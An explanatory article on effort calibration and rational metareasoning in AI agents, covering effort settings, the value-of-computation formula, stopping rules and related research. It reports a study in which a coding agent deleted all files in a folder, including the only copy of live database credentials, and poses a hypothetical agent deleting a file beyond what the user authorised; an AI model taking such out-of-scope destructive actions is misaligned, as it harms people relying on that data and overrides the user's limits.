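# Effort calibration in AI agents: rational metareasoning and alignment

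## What effort means for an AI agent

Effort calibration means matching the resources an AI agent uses on a task to the task's value. An agent that fixes a bug, researches a question or clears out a folder must repeatedly decide whether to think longer, look something up, run another check or finish. Each further step may improve the result, but it also uses computation, money or time, or changes somebody's files.

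Rational metareasoning is a theory that treats reasoning steps as choices, each with a value to be weighed against the resources it uses. If reasoning means solving a problem, Griffiths (2020) writes in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, then "meta-reasoning is solving the problem of how to solve the problem". Researchers distinguish the object level, where an agent decides what to do in the world, from the meta level, where it decides how to reason about what to do.

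### Models, tools and harnesses

A large language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, short pieces of text that the software maps to integers. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes the process for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the most probable, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. A 200-token response takes 200 passes through this computation, so more effort means more passes.

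On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. It can request an action only by writing a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool, such as a file reader or a web search, and gives its arguments. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that other software has to carry out the request. This software, called the harness, executes the call, feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. An agent is the model and the harness together. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines it as a system built on a language model that selects and executes actions through a harness.

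In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) says that every harness must have a loop, a tool interface, a way to manage what enters the model's limited window of text, and at least one control that works regardless of what the model does. Such a control can limit effort directly by ending a run at a time limit or a loop limit.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, divides the agent's loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit those files and run the tests again. The user has not specified how many files to read or how often to test, and both can vary widely. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model, working from one prompt as a single agent, took 20 minutes and $9 to produce a broken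 game. The same model took 6 hours and $200 to produce a working game under a fuller harness that coordinated several agents.

### What the effort setting changes

Current models generate reasoning tokens before and between their visible outputs, using them to break down the problem and compare approaches. A problem may take a few hundred of these tokens or tens of thousands. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, hides them from developers but bills for them as output. OpenAI and Anthropic both let the user adjust the amount of reasoning through an effort setting. Anthropic's levels are low, medium, high, xhigh and max, and some OpenAI models also offer minimal and none.

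An agent's effort setting controls more than how long it thinks. Anthropic's developer reference page, *Effort*, says the setting affects all the tokens in a response, including tool calls. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer calls, combines several operations into one, and acts without preamble. At higher levels, it makes more calls and may explain its plan first. Hallie adds that the setting also affects how many files the agent reads, how much it verifies, how broad its initial plan is, and how far it continues before checking in with the user. At low effort, Claude tends to ask the user for missing context rather than use tokens to find it.

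All of this is learned behaviour. The harness sends the effort level to the model with the prompt, and Anthropic has trained the model to respond differently to each level. Anthropic calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and a separate control sets a hard limit on output and cuts off the response there. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the first request after a user's message usually carries most of the reasoning, while later requests that only process tool results can skip it, even at xhigh and max. An agent on the highest setting could therefore list a folder's contents and issue a delete command with no reasoning in between.

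FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents, discovered the wider meaning of effort by accident when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort. The model in effect ignored standing instructions to research thoroughly, and raising the level to medium solved the problem. This is one firm's experience with a model that Anthropic has since replaced, but it matches Anthropic's advice on the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, which more often skips searches and checks, or finishes too soon, when given a long agent prompt at low effort.

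The same effort label can also mean different amounts of work. FutureSearch reads OpenAI's setting as mainly a limit on thinking, and Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5. An experiment that compares two models "at high effort" may therefore not hold the amount of work constant.

### Thinking, gathering information and acting

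In the broad sense, effort is everything an agent spends on a task: reasoning tokens, tool calls, time, money and actions. This definition is too coarse for questions of safety, as a small example shows.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, casually asked several coding agents to tidy up a folder of five files. Two were rubbish: scratch.tmp and .DS_Store, a file that macOS leaves behind. Two belonged to the project, README.md and notes.txt. The fifth, .env.old, looked like a leftover but held the only copy of the credentials for a live database. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, whereas a cautious agent would have deleted the two rubbish files and asked about the rest.

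The agent put too little effort into checking and too much into deleting. A single total of tokens or tool calls would not show this, so three kinds of effort need to be measured separately.

| Kind of effort | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Treats every old-looking name as rubbish | Notices that .env.old may hold credentials | Deliberates at length over .DS_Store |
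| Gathering information | Never checks whether another copy exists | Lists the folder, sees no current .env file, asks the user | Searches the whole disk and opens other credential files |
| Acting | Leaves scratch.tmp where it was | Deletes the two rubbish files | Deletes the project's files, or rewrites README.md and notes.txt |

Thinking uses tokens and time, but only acting changes anything outside the agent, and some of those changes can't be undone. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic notes that snapshots can't cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

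Gathering information falls somewhere between the two. Listing a folder is harmless, but running a test suite executes code, and opening .env.old would put live credentials into the model's context. Qu and colleagues count unauthorised reads of sensitive places, including dotfiles, as out-of-scope actions. The safe check that takes the least effort here is probably to ask the user.

An effort setting moves all three kinds of effort in the same direction. A user who raises it so that the agent takes more care before deleting something also gets an agent that tends to work longer before reporting back.

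### Where the idea comes from

The classical model of rational choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes under the name *homo economicus*, assumes an agent with complete information, perfect foresight and the means to solve any optimisation problem. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, recalls an odd consequence of taking this model literally, which the statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1950. Such an agent, offered a bet on the millionth digit of π, must stake any sum on the correct digit, however long the digit takes to compute. Good concluded that a theory of rationality should account for the time and effort that thinking takes. In papers of 1955 and 1956, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then taking it. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz (1987),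 in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, asked that an AI system pick the available reasoning strategy with the highest net value after accounting for the resources it uses, a property he called bounded optimality. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz et al., 1989) used the expected value of computation to control how much effort a system applies to a problem before it acts. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea its standard form in 1991 by treating each computation as an action that an agent selects for its expected effect on the eventual decision.

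### Calibrated effort

In Horvitz's example, a patient in intensive care develops breathing trouble, and an automated system must decide whether to give a costly treatment for a suspected condition. The decision depends on the probability that the patient has the condition, and more computation yields a more precise estimate. Horvitz assigns a value to each degree of precision, then multiplies it by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes, because "our patient has been gasping for breath". The product rises to a peak and then declines. After the peak, the estimate keeps improving, but delay reduces the answer's value by more than the added precision raises it. If the patient suddenly gets worse, the factor falls faster, and a rougher method that gives a usable estimate early becomes more valuable than the more precise one. Horvitz drew these curves to illustrate the reasoning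 and did not measure them, but they show that there is a best time to stop computing, which depends on the situation as well as on the problem.

An agent's effort is calibrated when it keeps working as long as the expected benefit of doing so outweighs the downsides for everyone affected, and then stops. An agent underthinks if it stops while more computation would still be worthwhile, and overthinks if it continues past that point. Overthinking wastes tokens and can also lead to errors. Anthropic warns users that a model with its effort set too high may reach a correct answer, keep verifying it, and then abandon it.

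This definition counts what happens "to everyone affected", whereas ordinary product advice weighs the quality of an answer against speed and the user's bill. If .env.old disappears, the people who depend on the database are harmed. The stakes of a decision are what it can gain or lose for them as well as for the user, and an easy task can have high stakes. One of the five deletions could be a disaster, even though tidying a folder is easy and looks like an obvious candidate for low effort under Anthropic's rule of thumb, which suggests it for simpler tasks that need speed and low cost. Asking the user takes only a few dozen tokens and a moment of their attention, but an agent that set its effort by difficulty alone would save effort on the deletion that most needs checking.

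More checking is not always better. Good's principle, an old idea in decision theory, holds that nobody should refuse free information. On the traditional account, which Wheeler sets out in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, every apparent exception involves information that was not really free. An agent's checks are never quite free, because even a question uses up some of the user's patience. An agent that asks about every file, including scratch.tmp and .DS_Store, leaves the user to do the work it was given.

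Effort calibration differs from capability, which is what a model can do when it tries. When Claude gets something wrong, Hallie suggests asking whether it did not try hard enough or did not know enough. An agent that skipped a file or never ran the tests needs more effort, but one that had the relevant context, clearly tried and still failed needs a better model, since changing the effort level does not change the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training, which hold what it knows). The distinction is useful but slightly blurred, because judging whether a check is worthwhile also takes knowledge. A model that has never learned what an .env file is will see no reason to check one.

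Obedience to scope is a separate matter. Scope is the set of actions that the user has authorised, openly or by implication. An overeager action falls outside it while the agent pursues the user's own goal, and Qu and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorisation rather than capability. *SNARE* (2026), a study of the same behaviour, observes that benchmarks that score only task completion count such side effects as success. Gertler and colleagues point out that even a correctly isolated process can carry out an unauthorised, destructive operation inside its own workspace.

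An agent can calibrate its effort well and still exceed its authority. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete only the scratch files. The agent investigates .env.old for as long as further checking is worthwhile, finds a second copy of the credentials in the company's password store, correctly concludes that the file is redundant, and deletes it. The agent put in the right amount of effort, but the user hadn't authorised the deletion. Another agent could spend its whole budget deciding whether to delete scratch.tmp, which would be poorly calibrated effort but within scope.

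Good calibration would keep an agent from exceeding its authority only if the agent correctly weighed the harm a breach does to others. Users set limits partly because they would rather not depend on the agent's estimate of that harm. A limit gives them little protection if the agent crosses it whenever it expects a net benefit.

One question is whether too much or too little effort causes harm by making agents more likely to produce unrequested side effects, acquire resources or overrun their budgets. There are hints that too much effort does. Anthropic lists work that expands past the request as one sign of too much effort, and its developer documentation says Claude Opus 4.7 keeps to what the user asked at lower effort levels. But these are a vendor's tips for tuning a product, and neither includes a measured rate. Another question is whether developers can train agents to match their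 effort to what a task is worth, and what else such training changes in them.

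## How the value of a computation is worked out

Judging whether an agent's effort is calibrated requires a way to value one more step of thinking or checking. The method grew out of an older question in decision analysis about how much someone should pay for a piece of information. Ronald Howard gave the standard answer in his 1966 information value theory. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, treats the value of a computation as the same kind of quantity, except that the agent gets the information by thinking instead of buying it from outside.

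### A worked example

Suppose an agent must choose one of two software libraries for a project. Option A, which the agent knows well, is worth 10 to the user. Option B is worth 14 if it works with the rest of the project and 4 if it doesn't, and both outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 14 or 4. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that has to choose now takes A and gets 10. If the agent can first run a test that reveals B's true worth, half the time it finds that B is worth 14 and switches to B. The other half, it finds that B is worth 4 and stays with A. It then gets 12 on average, so the test is worth 2, minus the value of the time and computation it uses.

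If B were worth 4 or 9 instead, the test would still remove all doubt about B, but the agent would choose A whatever the result. The test's net value would therefore be zero minus its cost.

Most real tests are less reliable. If this one is right 80% of the time, a good result raises B's expected worth to 12 and the agent switches, while a bad result lowers it to 6 and the agent stays with A. The agent's choice is then worth 11 on average, so the test is worth 1. At 60% reliability, a good result only makes B's expected worth equal to A's, so the test is worth nothing even though it still gives some information about B.

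### The formula

Russell and Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* generalised this calculation as the value of computation (VOC). De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as:

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | b′] − maxₐ E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| b | What the agent believes before the computation | A is worth 10; B is worth 4 or 14 with equal chance |
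| c | The computation it is considering | The perfect test of B |
| b′ | What it believes afterwards, which it can't know in advance | B is certainly worth 4, or certainly worth 14 |
| a | An action open to the agent | Choosing A, or choosing B |
| U(a) | Utility: how good the outcome of that action is | 10 for A; 4 or 14 for B |
| cost(c) | What the computation uses up, in the same units as utility | The price of the test |

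E stands for an average weighted by probability, the vertical bar means "given", and maxₐ takes the highest value over the available actions. The expected utility of the best action on present beliefs, maxₐ E[U(a) | b], is 10. On the new beliefs, the same quantity, maxₐ E[U(a) | b′], is 10 or 14, depending on the result of the computation. The outer E averages over the possible results, which gives 12. This is 2 more than the 10 expected on present beliefs, and subtracting the computation's cost from that 2 gives the VOC. An agent that follows the theory runs the computation with the highest VOC, and acts once no computation has a positive VOC.

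A computation can be valuable even when it lowers the value the agent expects to get. Suppose that A is worth 6 or 14 with equal chance and B is worth 9 for certain. The agent favours A, whose average is 10. If a computation then shows that A is worth only 6, the agent switches to B and expects 9 instead of 10. Without the computation it would have chosen A and got 6, so the computation gains it 3. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book, expresses this benefit as the utility of the action chosen after computing minus the utility of the earlier favourite, both judged on the new evidence.

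In practice an agent has to estimate these quantities, for instance from statistics on how similar computations turned out. Rough estimates can be good enough. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes an Othello program that soundly beat alpha-beta, a standard game-search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function. The paper also shows that the common simplifying assumption that the agent will act after just one more computation does not hold in general, so sequences of computations need a fuller treatment.

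The result also depends on whose gains and losses the agent includes in U. Take .env.old, the file that held the only copy of a live database's credentials. Suppose deleting a useless file is worth 1, destroying those credentials is worth −1,000, and leaving the file alone is worth 0. An agent that sees a 1-in-2,000 chance that the file matters expects about 0.5 from deleting it. If it asks the user first, it expects almost 1, because it will then delete the file only when that is safe. Asking is therefore worth about 0.5, and if taking up the user's attention counts as a loss of 0.1, the agent should ask. An agent that ignores the harm to the database's users, or puts the risk at zero, will see no value in asking and will delete the file without doing so.

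At a 1-in-10 risk, asking is worth 0.9, which is not much more. Without asking, the agent would now leave the file alone, so the only benefit of asking is that it can tidy up if given permission.

### What a computation costs

Fees for tokens, searches and rented computers are the easiest costs to measure. De Sabbata and colleagues turn the value of computation (VOC) into a reward for training language models, and the only cost they count is a fixed amount per token.

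The harm from delay is harder to estimate, because it depends on the situation, which the agent may not know. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes a version of Horvitz's intensive-care case in which an automated assistant may recommend a mechanical ventilator. Ventilating a patient who doesn't need it may lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. Leaving respiratory failure untreated may lead to cardiac arrest. The assistant should recommend the ventilator once the probability of respiratory failure passes a threshold. If the patient is in respiratory failure, treatment loses value while the assistant computes that probability, until it is no better than no treatment. If she isn't, waiting is assumed to do her no harm.

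The assistant only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. On a computer of the time, the range of possible values for the probability typically halved every 36 seconds. In preliminary tests, the program could provide much of the benefit of a complete calculation well before finishing one.

Opportunity cost arises when several decisions draw on the same budget. Sezener gives the example of a tournament chess player deciding whether to keep thinking about a move or save the time for later in the game. An agent with one token budget for five tasks faces the same choice. Suppose the library test, worth 2, would use up the last of the budget, and the same tokens would gain 5 on another task. The opportunity cost of the test is then 5, so the agent should skip it even if its fee is a few cents.

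Other drawbacks of a computation are easier to overlook. Horvitz counts it against a computation when a physician can't understand the reasons for the machine's resulting recommendation. An agent in a changing environment can do damage by thinking for too long, as when a robot hits something while it is still planning. When the computation is a tool call, any disruption the call causes should also count against it.

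### When delay becomes dearer

Horvitz divides the value of computing into two parts. The object-related value is the expected utility of the best action or result now available to the agent. The inference-related value is the expected harm from the computing itself, such as delay. If the overall value is simply the first minus the second, the agent should stop when the harm from one more moment of thinking would equal the improvement in the result.

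Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, work this out for a reasoner whose answer improves quickly at first and then ever more slowly, approaching a full value of 1. Apart from a small charge for working out when to stop, the net value after t seconds is:

1 − e^(−kt) − ct

Here k is the speed at which the answer improves and c is the cost of each second of delay. The answer's rate of improvement falls to c after ln(k/c)/k seconds, which is the best time to stop. With k set at 0.1, the results are:

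| Cost per second | Best thinking time | Share of full value reached | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16.09 seconds | 80% | 0.48 |
| 0.04 | 9.16 seconds | 60% | 0.23 |
| 0.08 | 2.23 seconds | 20% | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0 seconds | 0% | 0 |

Horvitz and Breese give the times and net values for costs of 0.04 and 0.08, and the other values follow from their formula. The numbers are illustrative. Each doubling of the cost shortens the best thinking time by about seven seconds, until it reaches zero. Doubling the stakes adds seven seconds.

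The same formula shows why an agent shouldn't always think longer about harder problems. With the penalty for time fixed at 0.04 per second, the best thinking time for an easy problem, where k is 0.5, is 5.1 seconds. As problems get harder and k falls, the best time rises to 9.2 seconds at a k of 0.1, then drops to 4.5 seconds at 0.05. When k is 0.04 or below, the best time is zero, because the answer improves too slowly to outweigh the penalty.

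Subtracting a steady cost is a simplification. The ventilator case doesn't fit it, since delay harms the patient only if she needs the treatment.

### Why extra computation can make a choice worse

By Good's principle, an ideal reasoner never expects a computation with zero cost to leave it worse off. Afterwards it can still take the action it would have taken anyway, and it will switch only if the new evidence favours another. In the formula, the action that is best under the new beliefs is at least as good, under those beliefs, as the old favourite. If the reasoner's beliefs are consistent, its new estimates of the old favourite's value average out to the old estimate. The benefit part of VOC is therefore zero or more, and only the cost can make the total negative.

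This is true only on average. With the 80%-reliable test, there is a 10% chance that B is worth 4 but passes, in which case the agent gets 4 instead of 10. But there is also a 40% chance that B is worth 14 and passes, and those gains outweigh the losses.

The argument assumes that the agent gives each result its proper weight and is able to ignore it, but real agents may do neither. Suppose the test of B is no better than a coin toss, but the agent treats it as proof. Half the time it switches to B, which is still worth only 9 on average, so it ends up with an average of 9.5 instead of 10. The test has a VOC of −0.5 even if it uses no time or compute.

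Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, argue that language-model agents run into this problem because they can't set a result aside. An ideal reasoner compares the action that the computation recommends with its original choice and takes the better one. In the agents they studied, an evaluation procedure picks an action and the agent carries it out, with no independent way to tell whether the procedure chose well. The benefit of the computation is then the value of the procedure's choice minus the value of the original choice, which is negative wherever the procedure tends to choose worse. This is consistent with the classical result, because these agents don't meet its conditions.

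The study used three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, in six environments. In four of these, the extra computation consisted of trial runs. The model proposed five actions, and the system tried each one in a copy of the environment, let the model continue for two more steps, and scored the outcome. It did this five times per action, then carried out the action with the highest average score. For programming and online shopping, the model instead wrote three complete programs or plans, and the system tried them out before choosing one. The findings may not carry over to much larger models, or to reasoning tokens, since trying out options differs from letting a model reason for longer.

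Running this procedure at every step raised the Qwen3-4B agent's success rate in five of the six environments. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, it rose from 49% to 97%. In Plancraft, a Minecraft-style crafting game, success fell from 29.8% to 22.8%, and the agent used about six times as many tokens. One plausible reason is that three-step trial runs are a poor test of whether a long crafting plan will work.

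### Why uncertainty is an unreliable guide

Many systems that ration extra computation have the agent compute more when it is uncertain. Li and colleagues tested this rule using token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They measured the correlation between entropy and the gain from extra computation, which must be positive for the rule to work.

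With Qwen3-4B, the correlation was +0.32 for programming and +0.13 for shopping, but −0.33 for HotpotQA, −0.29 for a text-based household game and −0.12 for FEVER, a fact-checking task. Changing the model could also reverse the sign. On FEVER, the correlation was −0.16 with Phi-3.5 and +0.43 with Llama-3.1.

Li and colleagues explain the reversals by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. An agent may be uncertain because it has several workable options. If it sees three ways to write a program, it can try all three, run the tests and keep one that passes. Or it may be uncertain because it has no sound basis for choosing. A fact-checking agent that has found no evidence about a claim gains little from comparing five ways to continue, since it has no evidence for any of them, and the comparison may compound its mistakes. Entropy can be equally high in both cases, so entropy alone can't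 distinguish them. The mix of cases depends on the task and on what the model already knows, which would explain why changing the model can reverse the correlation.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed, and weaker than the evidence for the reversals themselves. On HotpotQA, the correlation moved from −0.18 in the agent's early steps to −0.44 in the late ones, which fits the idea that agents settle the resolvable doubts first. When Li and colleagues put the correct evidence into the prompt, the correlation rose from −0.04 to +0.31, as the explanation predicts. But it also rose, to +0.12, when they restricted the available evidence, which should have lowered it. The starting figure of −0.04 is also far from the −0.33 they report elsewhere for the same model and task.

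A negative correlation shows that extra computation helps less in uncertain states, but it doesn't show that extra computation does harm there. Success rates are more direct evidence of whether it does. On FEVER, a Qwen3-4B agent succeeded 32.2% of the time with a method that samples five votes at each step and computes more when they disagree. The same agent with no extra computation succeeded 37.0% of the time and used about a sixteenth of the tokens.

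Li and colleagues also trained a gate, a small program that decides at each step whether to run the extra computation. They trained it on trials in which a coin toss made that decision, and it used entropy along with other features, such as the number of steps taken so far. They then reversed what the gate had learned, so that it favoured the steps it had previously avoided. Success on FEVER fell from 49.8% to 13.0%, far below what the agent achieved with no extra computation. Success on HotpotQA fell from 95.2% to 58.2%, which was still above the 49.0% achieved with no extra computation.

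Even the properly trained gate scored lower in Plancraft than the agent that never used the procedure (23.3% against 29.8%).

When an agent is unsure about .env.old, why it is unsure matters more than how unsure it is. Once the agent has listed the folder, thinking longer won't reveal whether another copy of the credentials exists, but asking the user might.

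## How an agent chooses its next computation and when to stop

A computation that is worth nothing alone may be worth doing when another follows it. In the earlier choice between two software libraries, A is worth 10 and B is equally likely to be worth 14 or 4. A single test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing in that case.

Suppose the agent can run a second test that is just as unreliable as the first but makes independent errors. If both tests pass, the chance that B is worth 14 rises to 9 in 13, and B's expected worth rises to 10.92. Both tests pass 26% of the time, so the pair is worth 0.26 × 0.92, or 0.24. The agent needs the second test only if the first one passes, which happens half the time, so it runs 1.5 tests on average. If each test subtracts 0.1, testing subtracts 0.15 on average and leaves a net gain of 0.09.

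An agent that looks only one step ahead values the first test at 0, subtracts the penalty for running it, and takes A without testing. If the agent can run any number of these tests at the same penalty, the best rule is to take B once passes outnumber failures by three, take A once failures outnumber passes by one, and otherwise keep testing. This rule runs 2.9 tests on average and gains 0.17 after subtracting the penalties.

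### Reasoning as a decision process

A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step choice. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) uses this model to describe reasoning, though it usually describes the outside world.

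In this meta-level Markov decision process, a state is what the agent believes, given the results of its computations so far. The actions are the available computations, plus "stop". Each computation costs c and moves the agent to a new belief. Stopping ends the process and earns the expected utility of whichever action now looks best. A meta-level policy is a rule that picks a computation or "stop" in every state, and its value is:

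E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | b_N] − cN ]

Here N is the number of computations the agent runs before stopping, and b_N is its belief at that point. In the library example, the belief depends only on how far passes lead failures:

| Lead of passes | Expected worth of B | Value of one more test by itself | Value of learning B's true worth | Best choice at 0.1 per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8.00 | 0 | 1.60 | Stop, take A |
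| 0 | 9.00 | 0 | 2.00 | Test |
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.48 | 2.40 | Test |
| 2 | 10.92 | 0 | 1.85 | Test |
| 3 | 11.71 | 0 | 1.37 | Stop, take B |

Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation, which here is 2 / 0.1, or 20 tests. This limit applies only to the average, so a single run can exceed it. If passes and failures keep alternating, the lead moves between 0 and 1 and the agent never reaches a stopping point. After 21 tests it has spent 2.1, more than certainty about B was worth at the start, but it should still continue because the money already spent does not affect what the next test will bring. Such long runs are very unlikely. Hay and colleagues used a similar case to refute the intuition that an ideal reasoner never spends more on a decision than the decision is worth.

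### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Most problems have far more states than the five that matter in the library problem. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues studied an agent that plans a route through a branching tree. Each place in the tree is worth +1 or −1, and before setting off the agent can give up some reward to find out what a place is worth. A tree of height 3 has 15 places, each known to be good, known to be bad or still unknown, so there are about 14 million possible states of belief. A tree of height 4 has 31 places and about 600 trillion states. The researchers computed the best policy for heights 2 and 3 but not for taller trees, because each would have taken much longer than six hours.

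Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that several simple versions of the problem are NP-hard, so faster computers would not remove the difficulty. A fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of notoriously hard problems. In one of their examples, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, or not dig, which is worth 1. Gold is worth 5 but has only a 1-in-8 chance of being there. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, and each has an even chance. The robot has 5 units of time. Testing for silver takes 3 units, and testing for gold or copper takes 2. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, because copper could no longer change its choice. If it finds none, it should test for copper. This is easy to work out with three sites, but with many options, just picking the best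 first test is NP-hard, even if each option allows only one test with two possible results.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives a milder result for a narrower choice, in which the agent decides only whether to keep its planner running or act on the plan so far. Finding the best times to think then takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to the end. This is little help in practice, because an agent that has run its planner to the end has already done the computation it was trying to avoid, and the proof assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner will behave.

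### Looking one step ahead

The usual shortcut is the myopic approximation, which values each computation as though it were the last. It is exact when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. When this condition fails, the myopic rule stops too early, as at leads of 0 and 2 in the library example. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy runs a computation wherever the myopic rule does, so the myopic rule never stops too late.

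The loss can be large. In a simulated choice among 25 options, the myopic rule soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice, so its results stopped improving however small the penalty for each computation became. Hay and colleagues also tested a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option. It beat every other policy they compared, including the myopic rule, but it works only where learning about one option reveals nothing about the others.

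Lin defends the myopic assumption by arguing that the agent reconsiders at every step and can still think later. That is reasonable for a drone making many small movements, but it doesn't help an agent whose next action is irreversible. For example, if the agent deletes .env.old, it can't recover the credentials by thinking more afterward.

### Learning to estimate the value

Callaway and colleagues' method, Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS), starts from two limits on a computation's value that are easier to compute than the value itself. Before any penalty for computing is subtracted, a computation followed by the best continuation is worth at least its myopic value, because the agent could stop after it, and at most the value of perfect information. At the start of the library example, these limits are 0 and 2.

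BMPS estimates the value of computation as a mixture:

VOC ≈ w₁ × myopic value + w₂ × value of perfect information + w₃ × value of perfect information about the relevant unknowns − w₄ × cost

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, to allow for the cost of later computations. The training procedure tries different weights on thousands of practice problems and keeps those with the best average result after subtracting the cost of computation. The library example has only one unknown, so it doesn't need the third term. Setting w₁ to 0.8, w₂ to 0.2 and w₄ to 3.5 by hand gives the best choice in all five rows of the table. At a lead of 0, for instance, the estimate is 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05, which is just enough to justify a test.

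Callaway and colleagues compared BMPS with other methods on two harder kinds of problem. Scores are average rewards minus the penalty for computation, and the planning scores are also divided by tree height.

| Method | Choosing among 2 to 5 options | Planning in trees of height 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 0.660 | Too slow to compute |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 (adapted for trees) |
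| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network, a general learning method | 0.58 | – |
| As many computations as possible | 0.20 | −1.74 |

On the trees small enough to solve exactly, BMPS reached 98.4% of the optimum. On a simpler task, deciding when to stop gathering evidence for a yes-or-no prediction, it was never more than 5.2% below the optimum and averaged 20.3% above the myopic rule. These are toy problems, and they favour the method because the agent has an exact model of what each computation will do to its beliefs, which Callaway and colleagues name as a limitation. They add that the time needed to compute the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

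### Valuing simulated futures

Monte Carlo tree search, a simulation method used in game-playing programs, builds a tree of possible moves, plays out simulated continuations and chooses the move that looks best from the results. UCT, a popular rule for deciding where to simulate next, comes from the theory of gambling problems in which every trial wins or loses real money, so it tends to simulate poor-looking moves too rarely. Losing a simulated game only uses computing time, and a poor-looking move may be the one most worth checking. The gambling theory also doesn't include the option to stop simulating.

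Hay and colleagues modified a Go program to choose the first move of each simulation by the estimated value of the information it would provide. The program stopped simulating when that estimate fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. On a small 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per turn, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version. Hay and colleagues chose the threshold, one millionth, through trial runs because nobody knew how much using a simulation reduced the program's chance of winning.

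A move's value also depends on how much thinking the agent will do after making it. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) illustrates this with two rooms, one with two boxes of money and the other with five. You choose a room and then take one box from it. Suppose each box is equally likely to hold 0 or 100. If you must pick a box blindly, both rooms are worth 50. If you can look inside all the boxes in the room before picking one, the first room is worth 75 and the second about 97.

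The static value of a move assumes that the agent will do no further computation, while the dynamic value assumes that it will resolve all its remaining uncertainty. In reality, the agent will usually do something in between. In peg solitaire, a one-player board game, choosing simulations by static value worked best when the program could run only a few. With many simulations, choosing by dynamic value matched the best rival method. Calculating either value takes a lot of computation, and Sezener and Dayan concede that it may be worthwhile only when the simulations do too.

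### Programs that can stop at any time

An agent doesn't need to value each computation separately if it knows how its answer tends to improve with time. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term anytime algorithm for a program that can stop at any moment and still return a result. Its performance profile is the curve that relates running time to the expected quality of the result. Horvitz and Breese calculated their best stopping times from such a curve.

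Such curves make planning easy only if returns always diminish. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a newspaper company has until 5 am to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third. The extra hour changes the whole plan because the third city's program shows little benefit until late in its run. Many real programs have a similar setup phase, and dividing time among such programs is NP-hard even when every curve is perfectly predictable. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to manage systems built from several anytime algorithms.

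Real curves are also hard to predict. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) deals with robots that plan a path and keep shortening it. The path may suddenly get much shorter when the planner finds a different way around an obstacle, so extrapolating from the curve so far is a poor guide to what comes next. The method learns from earlier runs how solution quality changes over time, and uses this to derive a stopping rule. Checking progress also takes effort. *Locating phase transitions in computationally hard problems* (2010) describes a monitoring policy by Hansen and Zilberstein that includes a penalty for each check.

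### The regress objection

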